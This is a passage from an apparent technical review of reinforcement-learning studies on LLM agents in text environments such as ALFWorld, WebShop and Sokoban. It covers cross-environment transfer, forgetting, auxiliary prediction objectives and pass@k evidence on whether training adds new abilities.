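| V2 | ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 † | **38.2** |

Of the 18 scores in environments the agent never trained in, 16 fell. The other two, both in Sokoban, each rose by less than two points. The average change was −9.5 points from V1 and −4.4 from V2.

Some of the smaller losses may be noise in the starting scores. Every starting score in the table matches a whole number of successes in 128 attempts (33 successes, for example, give 25.8%), so each probably comes from a single test of that size, which would have a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The V2 agents' twelve losses are all measured against four of these scores, so one score that was too high by chance would make several agents appear to get worse. V1's three losses of 15 points or more are too large to explain this way.

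### Failed transfer and forgetting

Training may fail to raise an agent's score in an environment it never trained in for two reasons. In *failed transfer*, what the agent learned doesn't help there, so its score stays about the same. In *forgetting*, training damages an ability the model already had, and the score falls. Both can happen at once, and useful new habits can hide some forgetting because a test score measures only the net effect.

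V1's WebShop results are the clearest case of forgetting. Twenty steps of WebShop training raised the model's success rate from almost zero to 34.4%, and later training in ALFWorld or Sokoban cut it to about 15%. These two drops, of about 19 points each, are the largest in the table, but both retrained models still score about 15 points above the untrained Llama.

Seven of the 18 outside tests, marked with daggers, were in strictly unseen environments. Four were V1's tests in ALFWorld and Sokoban after later training elsewhere, since V1 had never trained in either environment. The other three were V2's Sokoban tests, since V2 had already trained on rollouts from the other three environments. Scores fell by an average of 4.3 points in the seven strictly unseen tests and 7.2 points in the other eleven. Forgetting earlier training in the test environment therefore makes the overall result look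 worse, but it doesn't account for all of the losses.

The largest strictly unseen loss was in ALFWorld, where V1 dropped from 25.8% to 10.8% after WebShop training. Without that case, the average strictly unseen loss is 2.5 points. The model had never trained in ALFWorld, so it can't have forgotten training from there. It may have lost a more general ability from pretraining, or learned shopping habits that don't work in a household. A few steps of training in ALFWorld could help distinguish these explanations from a complete loss of the skill, because an agent that still had most of the ability should recover faster than V1 would learn. Liu, Guan and colleagues do not report such a test.

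### Why one average is positive and the other negative

Prior training explains part of the disagreement. Xi and colleagues started from models with no practice in any of the five environments, so their agents had no environment-specific training to forget. The choice of environments also matters, given how much of the gain Xi and colleagues found came from BabyAI, which the other study did not use. But the two studies share WebShop and ALFWorld, and there too the results differ:

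| Test | Xi, 3B | Xi, 7B | Liu and Guan, V1 | Liu and Guan, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld after WebShop training | 13.2 → 23.1 | 26.6 → 24.1 | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |
| WebShop after ALFWorld training | 15.3 → 21.9 | 28.6 → 34.3 | 34.4 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 30.5 |

Three of the four Qwen scores rose and all four Llama scores fell. The comparison isn't exact, because Xi and colleagues' WebShop scores may include partial credit.

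The prompts could account for some of the difference. Xi and colleagues' agents received a list of valid actions only in BabyAI, so in most environments they had to learn to write commands that the environment would accept. That skill could help almost anywhere. Liu, Guan and colleagues' agents could always choose from a list, so they had less of it to learn. Neither study compared runs that differed only in whether the agent received a list.

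The model family may also affect transfer. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on identical mathematics problems and found that their scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. If the same holds for agents, the amount of transfer between two environments depends on the model, so measuring it with one model isn't enough. In Xi and colleagues' agent experiments, BabyAI training helped one of their two models in WebShop and harmed the other.

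Other studies have also found mixed results. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in one of six social environments at a time and tested it in all six. Training on job interviews improved scores in four of the other environments, while training on calendar scheduling caused large drops in two. In the multi-turn visual games of *Gym-V*, gains rarely carried over from one game to another, and training on a game about crossing a frozen lake made an agent worse at the number puzzle 2048.

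### Which training environments did the least damage?

Liu, Guan and colleagues looked for properties of an environment that go with smaller losses elsewhere. They measured the average amount of text in the state and the average length of a rollout, using 128 rollouts of V2 in each environment. The last two columns below give the results of training V2 for 150 steps, in percentage points:

| Training environment | Characters in the state | Steps per rollout | Gain in training environment | Average change elsewhere |
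|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

Training in ScienceWorld or Sokoban, which both have long states and long rollouts, harmed performance in unseen environments the least. WebShop also has long states, but its rollouts are shorter. ALFWorld has long rollouts but much less text. Liu, Guan and colleagues suggest that an agent generalises better if training requires it to extract information from a lot of text and plan over many steps.

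Realism seemed to matter less. ALFWorld's household tasks look much more like ScienceWorld's experiments than Sokoban's puzzles do, but V2 scored 13.0% in ScienceWorld after Sokoban training and 10.0% after ALFWorld training. The paper describes this as stronger generalisation from Sokoban. However, V2 scored 18.0% before training, so both kinds of training lowered its score, and Sokoban training lowered it less.

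Longer training made agents forget more, but that doesn't explain all the differences between training environments. The table suggests that agents forgot more simply because they had learned more, since ALFWorld had the largest gain and the largest loss, and ScienceWorld had the smallest of each. To check this, Liu, Guan and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for 300 steps, until its gain there had reached 68 points. Its average loss elsewhere grew from 3.7 to 4.7 points, still smaller than the 6.7 points lost after ALFWorld training. Extending ScienceWorld training to 240 steps roughly doubled the gain there and increased the average loss from 2.2 to 4.0 points.

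Both measures are crude. For rollout length, Liu, Guan and colleagues counted every failed rollout as 50 steps. V2 failed most of its tasks, so the average depends mainly on its failure rate, and ranking the environments by either one gives the same order. The measure may therefore reflect how difficult the tasks were for V2 more than how much planning they need. The amount of text depends on how the researchers wrote the prompts. Their example of a Sokoban state includes the game's rules and the coordinates of every wall, whereas a character grid could show the same puzzle in a few dozen characters.

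Four environments are also too few to identify a cause. Neither measure alone puts the environments in the right order, and a researcher could combine the two to fit many possible orders. The order also depends on the starting model. Liu, Guan and colleagues rank ALFWorld as the worst environment for training V2 but tied with Sokoban as the best for training V1. They call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive" and followed it with an experiment that adds irrelevant text to the training states.

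### Neither study isolates the effect of a completion reward

For the 7B model, training in the three environments with all-or-nothing rewards (SearchQA, TextCraft and ALFWorld) raised scores in environments outside training by an average of 5.2 points, compared with 0.8 for the two whose rewards Xi and colleagues class as dense. For the 3B model, the gain was larger with dense rewards (3.8 points) than with all-or-nothing rewards (3.0), so the results don't consistently suggest that completion rewards teach more general skills.

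The result also changes with the definition of "dense". Moving BabyAI, which gives no partial credit, to the all-or-nothing group leaves WebShop as the only dense environment. WebShop then comes out ahead for both models, by 4.8 points to 3.1 for the 7B model and 6.3 to 2.6 for the 3B model. The environments also differ in their commands, observations and tasks, so these gaps may have nothing to do with the reward.

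Liu, Guan and colleagues used the same reward scheme in all four environments, but it was not a pure completion reward. An agent received 10 for success, 0 for failure and a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action. GRPO magnifies this small penalty in groups where every rollout fails, as it did the tiny step scores in one of DERL's formulas. If seven of eight failed rollouts contain one invalid action each and the eighth contains none, the eighth receives an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone success would receive under a completion reward. At V1's starting success rate in Sokoban, at least a third of groups would contain only failures, so early training there may have taught the agent a good deal about avoiding invalid actions.

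A direct test would be to train the same starting model twice in one environment, once with a completion reward and once with partial credit, and then test both agents in other environments. WebShop would suit this well because it can give either kind of reward without changing its tasks or commands.

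## Experiments that change training to improve transfer

Researchers have tried to improve agents' performance outside their training tasks by changing their training environments, the text they read, whether they reason before acting, and what they practise before the main training. Some tests resemble the training tasks more than others, so similar gains can mean different things. A five-point gain in new ALFWorld rooms, for example, is little evidence that an agent has become better at shopping.

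### Training in one environment after another

Xi and colleagues took the 7B agents they had trained in a single environment until performance levelled off, and trained each one further in one of the other four environments, which gives 20 possible orders. They then tested every agent in all five environments, including the three in which it had never trained.

The agents kept most of what they had learned first. Their score in the first environment fell by an average of 2.0 points during the second stage. TextCraft scores fell the most, by 5.9 points on average and by 9.3 after SearchQA training. WebShop scores fell only from 86.5 to an average of 85.9. By contrast, V1, the Llama model with 20 steps of WebShop training, lost more than half of its WebShop success when it trained elsewhere. The Qwen agents may have forgotten so little because they had learned WebShop much more thoroughly before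 moving on, but the difference could also come from the model family.

Xi and colleagues trained agents in two environments in sequence. In 15 of the 20 orders, the agent scored lower in its second environment than an agent trained only there, and the average difference over all 20 was −2.3 points. The worst case was training on ALFWorld and then BabyAI, which ended with a BabyAI score of 75.6 instead of 88.8. These results are slightly worse than the paper's claim that sequential training matches or exceeds single-environment training in the second environment.

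The three remaining environments provide a test of transfer. The table compares the average change from the untrained model's score after training in one other environment and after training in two:

| Test environment | Untrained | Change after one other environment | Change after two other environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 | +3.9 | +7.4 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 | +4.2 | +6.0 |
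| ALFWorld | 26.6 | −1.4 | −3.6 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 | +10.6 | +7.9 |
| Average | – | +3.4 | +3.8 |

A second training environment therefore added almost nothing on average. Results improved in WebShop, SearchQA and TextCraft and got worse in ALFWorld and BabyAI. In ALFWorld, the agent scored below the untrained model in nine of the twelve possible training orders. Two environments may be too few to teach general skills, but these results give no sign that the agent had begun to learn them.

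The order of training made a large difference to some scores. Agents trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft and 10.0 points higher in ALFWorld than agents trained in the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI gives more helpful feedback, so starting there creates a curriculum from easy to hard. But agents trained in that order scored 10.7 points lower in WebShop. Order had the largest effect in BabyAI, where agents scored 76.3 after training in WebShop and then ALFWorld, but 49.7 after training in the reverse order. The paper reports one result for each order, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

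BabyAI training had also caused the worst transfer in the single-environment experiments, cutting the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Training the BabyAI agent further in SearchQA raised its WebShop score to 33.7, above the untrained model's, without any practice at shopping. Training it in ALFWorld instead raised the score only to 13.6, so the recovery depended on practising something similar to shopping.

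### Training in all five environments

Xi and colleagues also trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or on a random mixture of tasks, and the two approaches ended with similar scores. They tried only a few orders for the sequential training, and the order made little difference to the final result, although agents forgot more in ALFWorld and SearchQA than in the other environments.

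They conclude that training in several environments substantially improves generalisation. However, an agent trained in all five has no unseen environment left to be tested in. Mixing made more environments familiar, which is useful if the agent can be trained in the environments where it will work, but the experiment can't show whether the agent would cope with a sixth. Training on mixtures of four environments and testing on the fifth would measure this directly.

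### Adding irrelevant text to observations

Liu, Guan and colleagues noticed that training in environments with long observations did less damage to performance elsewhere. To test whether the amount of text was responsible, they made the observations longer without changing the tasks, rules or rewards. In ALFWorld, they inserted sentences about invented objects, such as a cracked bowl near the sink. In WebShop, they added advertisements, trivial product details and fake search results.

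They added this text to a random half of the rollouts and suggest increasing the amount until success in the training environment starts to fall significantly. In ALFWorld, a setting of 120 tokens adds about ten sentences to each observation. The invented objects can include mugs and knives, which real ALFWorld tasks require, so some of the text could mislead the agent as well as distract it.

The table shows percentage success rates outside the training environment, first without the extra text and then with it. As before, V1 had a little WebShop training, and V2 had supervised fine-tuning on rollouts from ScienceWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop.

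| Starting model | Training environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | ALFWorld | – | 15.2 → 23.8 | 14.0 → 11.2 | – |
| V1 | WebShop | 10.8 → 17.8 | – | 12.8 → 11.0 | – |
| V1 | Sokoban | 20.5 → 21.2 | 15.0 → 24.8 | – | – |
| V2 | ALFWorld | – | 30.5 → 30.3 | 9.8 → 11.0 | 10.0 → 12.5 |
| V2 | WebShop | 17.0 → 25.8 | – | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.8 → 15.5 |
| V2 | Sokoban | 20.0 → 20.8 | 34.0 → 37.0 | – | 13.0 → 13.0 |

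The extra text raised 11 of the 15 scores and reduced the average loss after training from 6.8 points to 4.0. Only one of them, V2's ALFWorld score after WebShop training, ended above the starting model's score.

Much of the benefit was in environments where the model had trained earlier. The three largest gains were all in such environments, two for V1 in WebShop and one for V2 in ALFWorld. The average gain was 1.2 points in the six tests in environments where the model had never trained, compared with 3.9 in the other nine.

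Liu, Guan and colleagues say that the experiment causally validates their hypothesis about the richness of observations, but it better supports a narrower claim about noise. The added text was noise, whereas Sokoban's long observations consist largely of rules and wall positions that the agent needs. Learning to ignore noise should help most in a noisy environment such as WebShop, and V1 improved there while getting worse in Sokoban. An experiment that lengthened observations with useful information would test the broader claim.

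The extra text can also make the training task harder without improving results in other environments. When V2 trained in ALFWorld, its success rate there fell from 82.5% to 78.5% and its WebShop success rate stayed the same.

### Training without written reasoning

In the main runs, the agent wrote out its reasoning before every action. Liu, Guan and colleagues repeated the training with agents that wrote only the action, both in training and in testing. The table gives V2's success rates with reasoning and then without it, with the training environment in bold:

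| Training environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | **82.5 → 73.2** | 30.5 → 1.0 | 9.8 → 6.5 |
| WebShop | 17.0 → 4.5 | **67.0 → 52.8** | 9.0 → 12.5 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 → 9.2 | 34.0 → 25.8 | **49.8 → 74.8** |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8 → 6.2 | 35.8 → 32.5 | 12.0 → 14.0 |

Outside the training environment, seven of these nine scores fell. The paper reports some of the losses as relative drops of more than 200%, but a success rate can't fall by more than 100%, so the rates themselves are more reliable.

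These agents also had to act without reasoning in the test, which could lower their scores even if training had done no extra damage. That may explain why every agent trained elsewhere without reasoning scored below 10% in ALFWorld. It can't explain the very low WebShop scores after ALFWorld training, because V2 still succeeded on 25.8% of WebShop tasks after training without reasoning in Sokoban, and on 32.5% after training that way in ScienceWorld. Training without reasoning in ALFWorld must have removed the agent's ability to do WebShop tasks without reasoning, or made it stop using that ability. V1 showed the same pattern, succeeding on 0.8% of WebShop tasks after ALFWorld training and 17.2% after Sokoban training.

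Liu, Guan and colleagues suggest that agents that act without reasoning learn shortcuts specific to their training environment. To separate this from the effect of reasoning during the test, they would need to train agents with reasoning and test them without it, and vice versa.

Scores in the training environment did not always show the loss. When V2 trained without reasoning, its success in the environment it trained in fell for ALFWorld and WebShop but rose by 25 points for Sokoban. V1's success in ALFWorld also rose, from 73.0% to 77.0%. In both cases where success rose, a researcher who looked only at the training environment would have dropped the reasoning and kept an agent that did worse in every other environment tested.

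### Supervised warm-up

V1 and V2 also provide a test of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data for V2 came from ScienceWorld (83%), ALFWorld (13%) and WebShop (4%), with none from Sokoban. V1 produced the ALFWorld and WebShop rollouts, and the researchers kept the failed ones.

After the same reinforcement learning in another environment, V2 lost much less than V1 in the environments that the warm-up covered. Over four comparisons, success in ALFWorld and WebShop fell by an average of 14.7 points for V1 and 4.7 for V2. For example, Sokoban training cut V1's WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.0%, but V2's only from 38.3% to 34.0%. One of the four comparisons is uncertain because the paper reports two different pairs of figures for WebShop success after ALFWorld training. The main results give 15.2% for V1 and 30.5% for V2, but the analysis of the warm-up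 gives 10.8% and 17.8%. If the second pair is correct, the warm-up reduced the loss much less in that case.

In Sokoban, which the warm-up left out, the pattern reversed. V1's success rose slightly after training in ALFWorld or WebShop, while V2's fell from 14.1% to 9.8% and 9.0% respectively. Liu, Guan and colleagues conclude that a warm-up protects abilities in the environments it covers but makes abilities in others easier to lose. The evidence for protection is stronger because it comes from two environments and shows larger differences. The evidence for harm comes only from Sokoban, where the starting score is probably accurate only to within about three points.

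Surprisingly, a small number of unfiltered rollouts protected V2's shopping ability. The model was imitating failures as well as successes, so it may have benefited just from seeing how the environment responds to different actions. Two other groups have developed training methods based on that kind of knowledge.

### Reaching states instead of finishing tasks

In *STATE2STATE*, Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to reach situations that a random explorer had found. The explorer tries permitted actions for hundreds of turns and records the observations that the environment returns. A program then picks one of these observations as a target, such as the message that the agent has heated a potato in the microwave. The agent starts where the explorer started and receives a reward of 1 if it produces exactly the same observation, or 0 if it runs out of turns.

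This is still a completion reward, but nobody has to write the tasks or a separate success check for each one. Lei and colleagues generated 4,256 targets in ALFWorld and 8,000 in ScienceWorld. They discarded targets they could not reproduce by replaying the explorer's actions. Human choices still had some influence on the targets, since the researchers favoured actions that change an object. Cleaning, heating and cooling make up a quarter of the ALFWorld targets, and all three are parts of standard ALFWorld tasks.

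The agents trained on these targets for up to 80 steps with GRPO and dynamic sampling, and then on ordinary tasks. The table compares their success rates in per cent with those of agents that trained only on ordinary tasks:

| Model | Test set | Ordinary training only | With state-reaching first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld, seen | 86.4 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld, unseen | 85.8 | 93.3 |
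| Qwen3-4B | ScienceWorld, seen | 51.0 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | ScienceWorld, unseen | 48.3 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld, seen | 91.4 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld, unseen | 93.3 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | ScienceWorld, seen | 56.0 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | ScienceWorld, unseen | 48.3 | 52.5 |

All eight scores improved, but on the standard test sets, which contain new instances rather than new kinds of task. The method did best in ScienceWorld when Lei and colleagues first fine-tuned the 4B model on a stronger model's successful rollouts. Adding a longer state-reaching stage between this fine-tuning and ordinary training raised success on the unseen set from 51.8% to 61.0%.

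The agents with the extra stage also had more training, and Lei and colleagues did not match the total compute. They set the length of ordinary training by when the baseline stopped improving, so training the baseline for longer might not have closed the gap. In ScienceWorld, the 4B agent with the extra stage needed about 50 steps of ordinary training to reach a score that the agent without it reached in 150, but the extra stage had already taken up to 80 steps, so it saved little time overall.

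Lei and colleagues also report "promising" generalisation across environments. They trained one agent to reach states in ScienceWorld and another on ordinary ScienceWorld tasks, then trained both in ALFWorld and tested them there. The first completed 245 of the 274 ALFWorld tasks and the second 238, while an agent with no ScienceWorld training completed 236. These differences could easily be due to chance. Because all three agents trained in ALFWorld, the experiment measures how much the earlier training helped them learn that environment, not how well an agent performs in an environment it has never seen.

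### Predicting what an action will do

In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to predict the environment's next observation. The agent reads the recent history and an action, reasons about the likely result and writes the observation it expects. An encoder converts the predicted and real observations into vectors, and in ALFWorld the reward is 1 if the two are close enough in meaning and 0 otherwise. The same model then trains on ordinary tasks with a success reward.

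The training examples come from the model's own rollouts. Since the easiest predictions have little to teach, Yu and colleagues removed most of them, which left 15,813 examples in ALFWorld. They averaged the following success rates over three runs. The τ²-bench tests involved customer-service requests in the same domains as the training requests:

| Training | ALFWorld, unseen | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
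| None | 6.8 | 31.9 |
| Prediction only | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| Tasks only | 79.2 | 38.0 |
| Prediction, then tasks | 90.1 | 43.7 |

Training on prediction alone, with no reward for finishing a task, raised success and cut the share of invalid or unhelpful actions in ALFWorld from 59% to 39%. A control run that used the same data but rewarded only correct formatting had almost no effect, so the benefit came from learning to predict.

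As with state-reaching, the gain on unseen tasks was measured in new ALFWorld rooms, and some of what the agent learned probably applies only to ALFWorld. The agent can't know what is on a side table it hasn't visited, so it can earn the reward there only by learning what tends to be on side tables in ALFWorld. In one example, the trained agent correctly looks for a knife on a countertop. Predicting that an action will fail if the agent is in the wrong place could be more useful elsewhere, but Yu and colleagues did not test their agents in another text environment.

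They did test whether the prediction stage damaged the model's general abilities, and compared it with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same examples. In ALFWorld, the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 67.2 after supervised fine-tuning, but only to 74.9 after reinforcement learning. Ordinary training then led to 82.3% in ALFWorld's unseen rooms for the supervised version, compared with 90.1% for the reinforcement learning version. A model can therefore forget much less while learning about an environment if it is rewarded for its own predictions than if it imitates the exact wording of the answers.

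### Training over several attempts

Jiang and colleagues trained their agent, LaMer, with up to three attempts at each task, all from the same starting state. LaMer reflects on its failures in writing and can read its earlier reflections during the next attempt. This is a form of *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which training across many tasks teaches a model how to adapt to a new one. During a test, the agent adapts through the text it reads, while its weights stay fixed.

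The method gives an action credit for success in later attempts. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the three attempts, and there is no discounting within an attempt, an action in the first attempt receives

G = g₁ + γg₂ + γ²g₃

with γ set to 0.6 by default. Suppose the agent spends its first attempt searching for a mug, finds it in the cabinet and runs out of turns. On the second attempt it goes straight to the cabinet and finishes the task. Ordinary training would give the first attempt a reward of 0, but here its actions receive 0.6. The reflection also earns credit from the next attempt, so the agent can learn to write more useful ones. A higher γ makes early exploration more valuable, and a lower one favours finishing quickly.

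For a fair comparison, Jiang and colleagues used groups of 24 single attempts for ordinary training and groups of eight three-attempt sequences for LaMer. The best γ differed between environments. LaMer also took two to three times as long to train, because the second attempt can't start until the first has ended.

The tests used harder puzzles and ALFWorld task types left out of training, although the paper's abstract refers to "previously unseen environments". When the researchers added boxes to Sokoban puzzles, LaMer outperformed ordinary training at every level, by about 10 points on the hardest. In Minesweeper, a game of locating hidden mines by deduction, its lead at the hardest level was about 5 points.

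LaMer's lead over the ordinary agent on the withheld ALFWorld task types may not mean that it generalises better. It led by 22.9 points on cooling tasks, which were withheld, but by almost as much (22.3 points) on cleaning tasks, which were part of training. LaMer may simply do better on any task with enough room for improvement.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that answer questions by searching. The agent makes its attempts in sequence, partly because parallel attempts may all reach the same wrong answer. An agent that can read its earlier searches can try something else.

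### Changes to the reward and changes to everything else

State-reaching, prediction and training over several attempts all change what the agent earns credit for, but none of the three groups tested an agent in a text environment left out of its training. The experiments that ran this test kept the task reward the same and changed something else, and success outside training still varied widely. After ALFWorld training with the same reward, V2 completed 30.5% of WebShop tasks with written reasoning and 1.0% without it. V1, which had no supervised warm-up, completed 15.2% after the same training with reasoning, or 23.8% when some of its training observations also contained irrelevant text.

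Transfer therefore depends heavily on choices other than the reward. We don't yet know whether it also depends on the reward, because none of these experiments changed the reward and then tested the agent in a held-out environment. Lei and colleagues came closest. They trained two agents in ScienceWorld, one to reach states and one to finish ordinary tasks, but then trained both in ALFWorld before reporting their scores there. Testing both agents in ALFWorld before training them there would show whether changing the training goal improves transfer.

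## Does training add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

A trained agent can score higher than its starting model because it completes tasks the starting model never could, or because it succeeds more often at tasks the starting model completed only occasionally. An average success rate can't separate these two cases, so researchers give each agent many attempts at every task and count the tasks it completes at least once.

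### Several attempts at the same task

*Pass@k* is the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Researchers usually run more than k attempts to get a steadier estimate. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, a random selection of k attempts contains a success with probability

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 successes in 16 attempts, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is 77%.

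Training can raise an agent's pass@1, its average success rate on a single attempt, while lowering its pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. Suppose an agent has to find a mug in each of ten kitchens and can search only one of five kinds of place per attempt. The untrained agent picks at random, so it succeeds 20% of the time in every kitchen. Its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@8 is 1 − 0.8^8, or 83%. Training then teaches it always to search the cabinets. The mug is in a cabinet in four of the kitchens, and the agent now succeeds in 90% of its attempts in those four and never in the others. Its pass@1 rises to 36%, but its pass@8 falls to 40%.

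In a new household that keeps mugs in drawers, the trained agent would fail every time, while the untrained one would find the mug within eight attempts 83% of the time. The trained agent would also struggle to correct this by learning from a completion reward, because its pass@8, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains a success, would be zero.

### Falling pass@8 in grid puzzles

In October 2025, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, reported this pattern in Sokoban, Sudoku and FrozenLake, the game about crossing a frozen lake. (This is a different group from the one that developed LOOP.) They trained four small models with PPO, and say that pass@1 rose slightly while pass@8 fell in all three environments. They call this *exploration collapse*. The table gives scores in per cent before and after standard training:

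| Model | Sokoban, pass@1 | Sokoban, pass@8 | FrozenLake, pass@1 | FrozenLake, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 5.5 → 16.9 | 25.8 → 35.9 | 8.1 → 22.8 | 32.8 → 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 16.3 → 25.6 | 47.3 → 34.0 | 17.2 → 22.1 | 49.2 → 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 12.5 → 31.4 | 35.9 → 35.5 | 6.9 → 7.6 | 26.9 → 16.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 8.3 → 21.2 | 33.2 → 39.8 | 10.2 → 10.8 | 41.0 → 24.6 |

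FrozenLake fits the description, since pass@8 fell for all four models. In Sokoban, pass@8 rose for two models, barely changed for a third and fell clearly only for the 1.5B model. In Sudoku, three of the models never succeeded before training, and the fourth stopped solving puzzles after it, falling to zero on both measures.

In ALFWorld and WebShop, both measures rose. Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that pass@8 falls where the observations are unfamiliar to the model. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Perplexity was between 6 and 12 for ALFWorld and WebShop but 164 for Sokoban grids, although guessing at random among the seven possible Sokoban symbols would give 7. But Sudoku boards, at 15.5, were only a little less predictable than WebShop pages, and the environments also differ in their rules and in how often the models succeed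 before training.

### Teaching the agent what its actions do

Their remedy, SPA, first adds the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to each observation. The model then plays the game, describing the current state and predicting the next one before it acts. A program replaces these descriptions and predictions with the true states, and the model trains on the corrected text by supervised fine-tuning. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows. For the 1.5B model, the scores were as follows, with pass@1 before the slash and pass@8 after it:

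| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 / 47.3 | 17.2 / 49.2 | 1.6 / 11.3 |
| Standard | 25.6 / 34.0 | 22.1 / 30.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Standard, with coordinates | 52.7 / 53.9 | 27.6 / 34.8 | 39.1 / 72.3 |
| SPA | 59.8 / 69.5 | 70.9 / 75.0 | 59.6 / 94.9 |

SPA ended with a higher pass@8 than the untrained model in all three environments. In Sokoban, coordinates alone accounted for about four fifths of the gain in pass@1 over standard training. The model's inability to read the grid may therefore have caused much of the original trouble. In FrozenLake, most of the gain came from the fine-tuning.

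The method depends on a simulator that reveals the true state. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on its own uncorrected beliefs, Sokoban pass@1 ended at 39.2%, lower than when the model had coordinates but no fine-tuning. They ran each experiment only once.

An agent trained with SPA in Sokoban was also tested in FrozenLake, where it had never trained. It scored 15.9% on pass@1, compared with 17.2% for the untrained model, and both scored 49.2% on pass@8. Sokoban training therefore didn't help in FrozenLake, but it didn't narrow the range of the agent's attempts there either. The researchers don't report this test for an agent with standard training, so we don't know whether exploration collapse carries over to a new environment.

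### When rollouts become alike

If an agent's behaviour narrows far enough, pass@1 can fall as well. *RAGEN* describes such a case, the "Echo Trap", in which models trained on their own rollouts came to repeat the same reasoning. In one game, the agent chose between options with uncertain payoffs. Early in training, it gave varied arguments about what the options' names suggested and how much each might pay, but later it wrote nearly the same text every time. Wang and colleagues found that runs were unlikely to recover once the size of the gradient jumped suddenly.

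Under the same reward, a run can collapse or stay stable depending on which tasks the agent practises. In FrozenLake, a PPO run stayed stable for 100 steps when it trained on every task, and for 140 when it kept only the 75% with the most varied outcomes. Keeping only 50% prevented the collapse.

WebShop training didn't collapse, which fits the idea that familiar text protects an agent. Wang and colleagues also point to the model's high starting score on WebShop. The two studies aren't independent evidence, because Chen, Zhu and colleagues built on *RAGEN*'s software.

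### Predicting observations before reinforcement learning

SPA needs true states, but an agent can also learn from observations it already has. Supervised fine-tuning normally masks them. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, removed the mask, so that the model also learned to predict what a computer terminal would print after each command. They then gave both versions the same GRPO training, with a 0-or-1 reward and groups of 16, and tested them on 89 new terminal tasks. The scores in per cent are from before and after GRPO:

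| Model | Fine-tuned to predict | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Actions | 4.5 → 5.6 | 16.9 → 18.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Actions and observations | 4.4 → 7.2 | 18.0 → 19.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Actions | 9.2 → 12.3 | 24.7 → 23.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Actions and observations | 7.9 → 11.0 | 22.5 → 27.0 |

For the 8B model, GRPO raised pass@1 by 3.1 points from either starting point. Pass@16 fell by one task from one starting point and rose by four tasks from the other, so the same reward can narrow or widen the set of tasks an agent completes. But these changes are small, and the standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

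The added variety seems useful. The agents that had learned to predict observations varied the first words of a command no more than the other agents did, but they varied its arguments and file paths more. When the researchers made the other 8B agent's word choices equally random, it completed no additional tasks. Learning to predict observations also helped on 225 code-editing tasks in six programming languages, although neither stage of training included this kind of task. Pass@1 was 13.9% for the 4B agent that had learned to predict observations and 9.7% for the one that had not. For the 8B agents, the figures were 14.2% and 12.7%.

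*ECHO* (2026) adds a term for predicting terminal output to the reinforcement-learning objective. If this term has too much weight, the agent can drift towards commands whose output is easy to predict but useless. Two other methods try to keep the model from learning to predict irrelevant text. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) limits the influence of unpredictable details such as product IDs, and *Model What Matters* (2026) uses the agent's later responses to choose which parts of an observation to predict.

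### Can training go beyond the starting model?

The best-known argument that training can't add abilities comes from single-turn reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them when allowed many. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, and that training makes it more likely to appear but loses some correct solutions.

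*What Broke & Why* reports the same crossover in a mathematics run, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. It concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. The pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the fall could come from a single problem.

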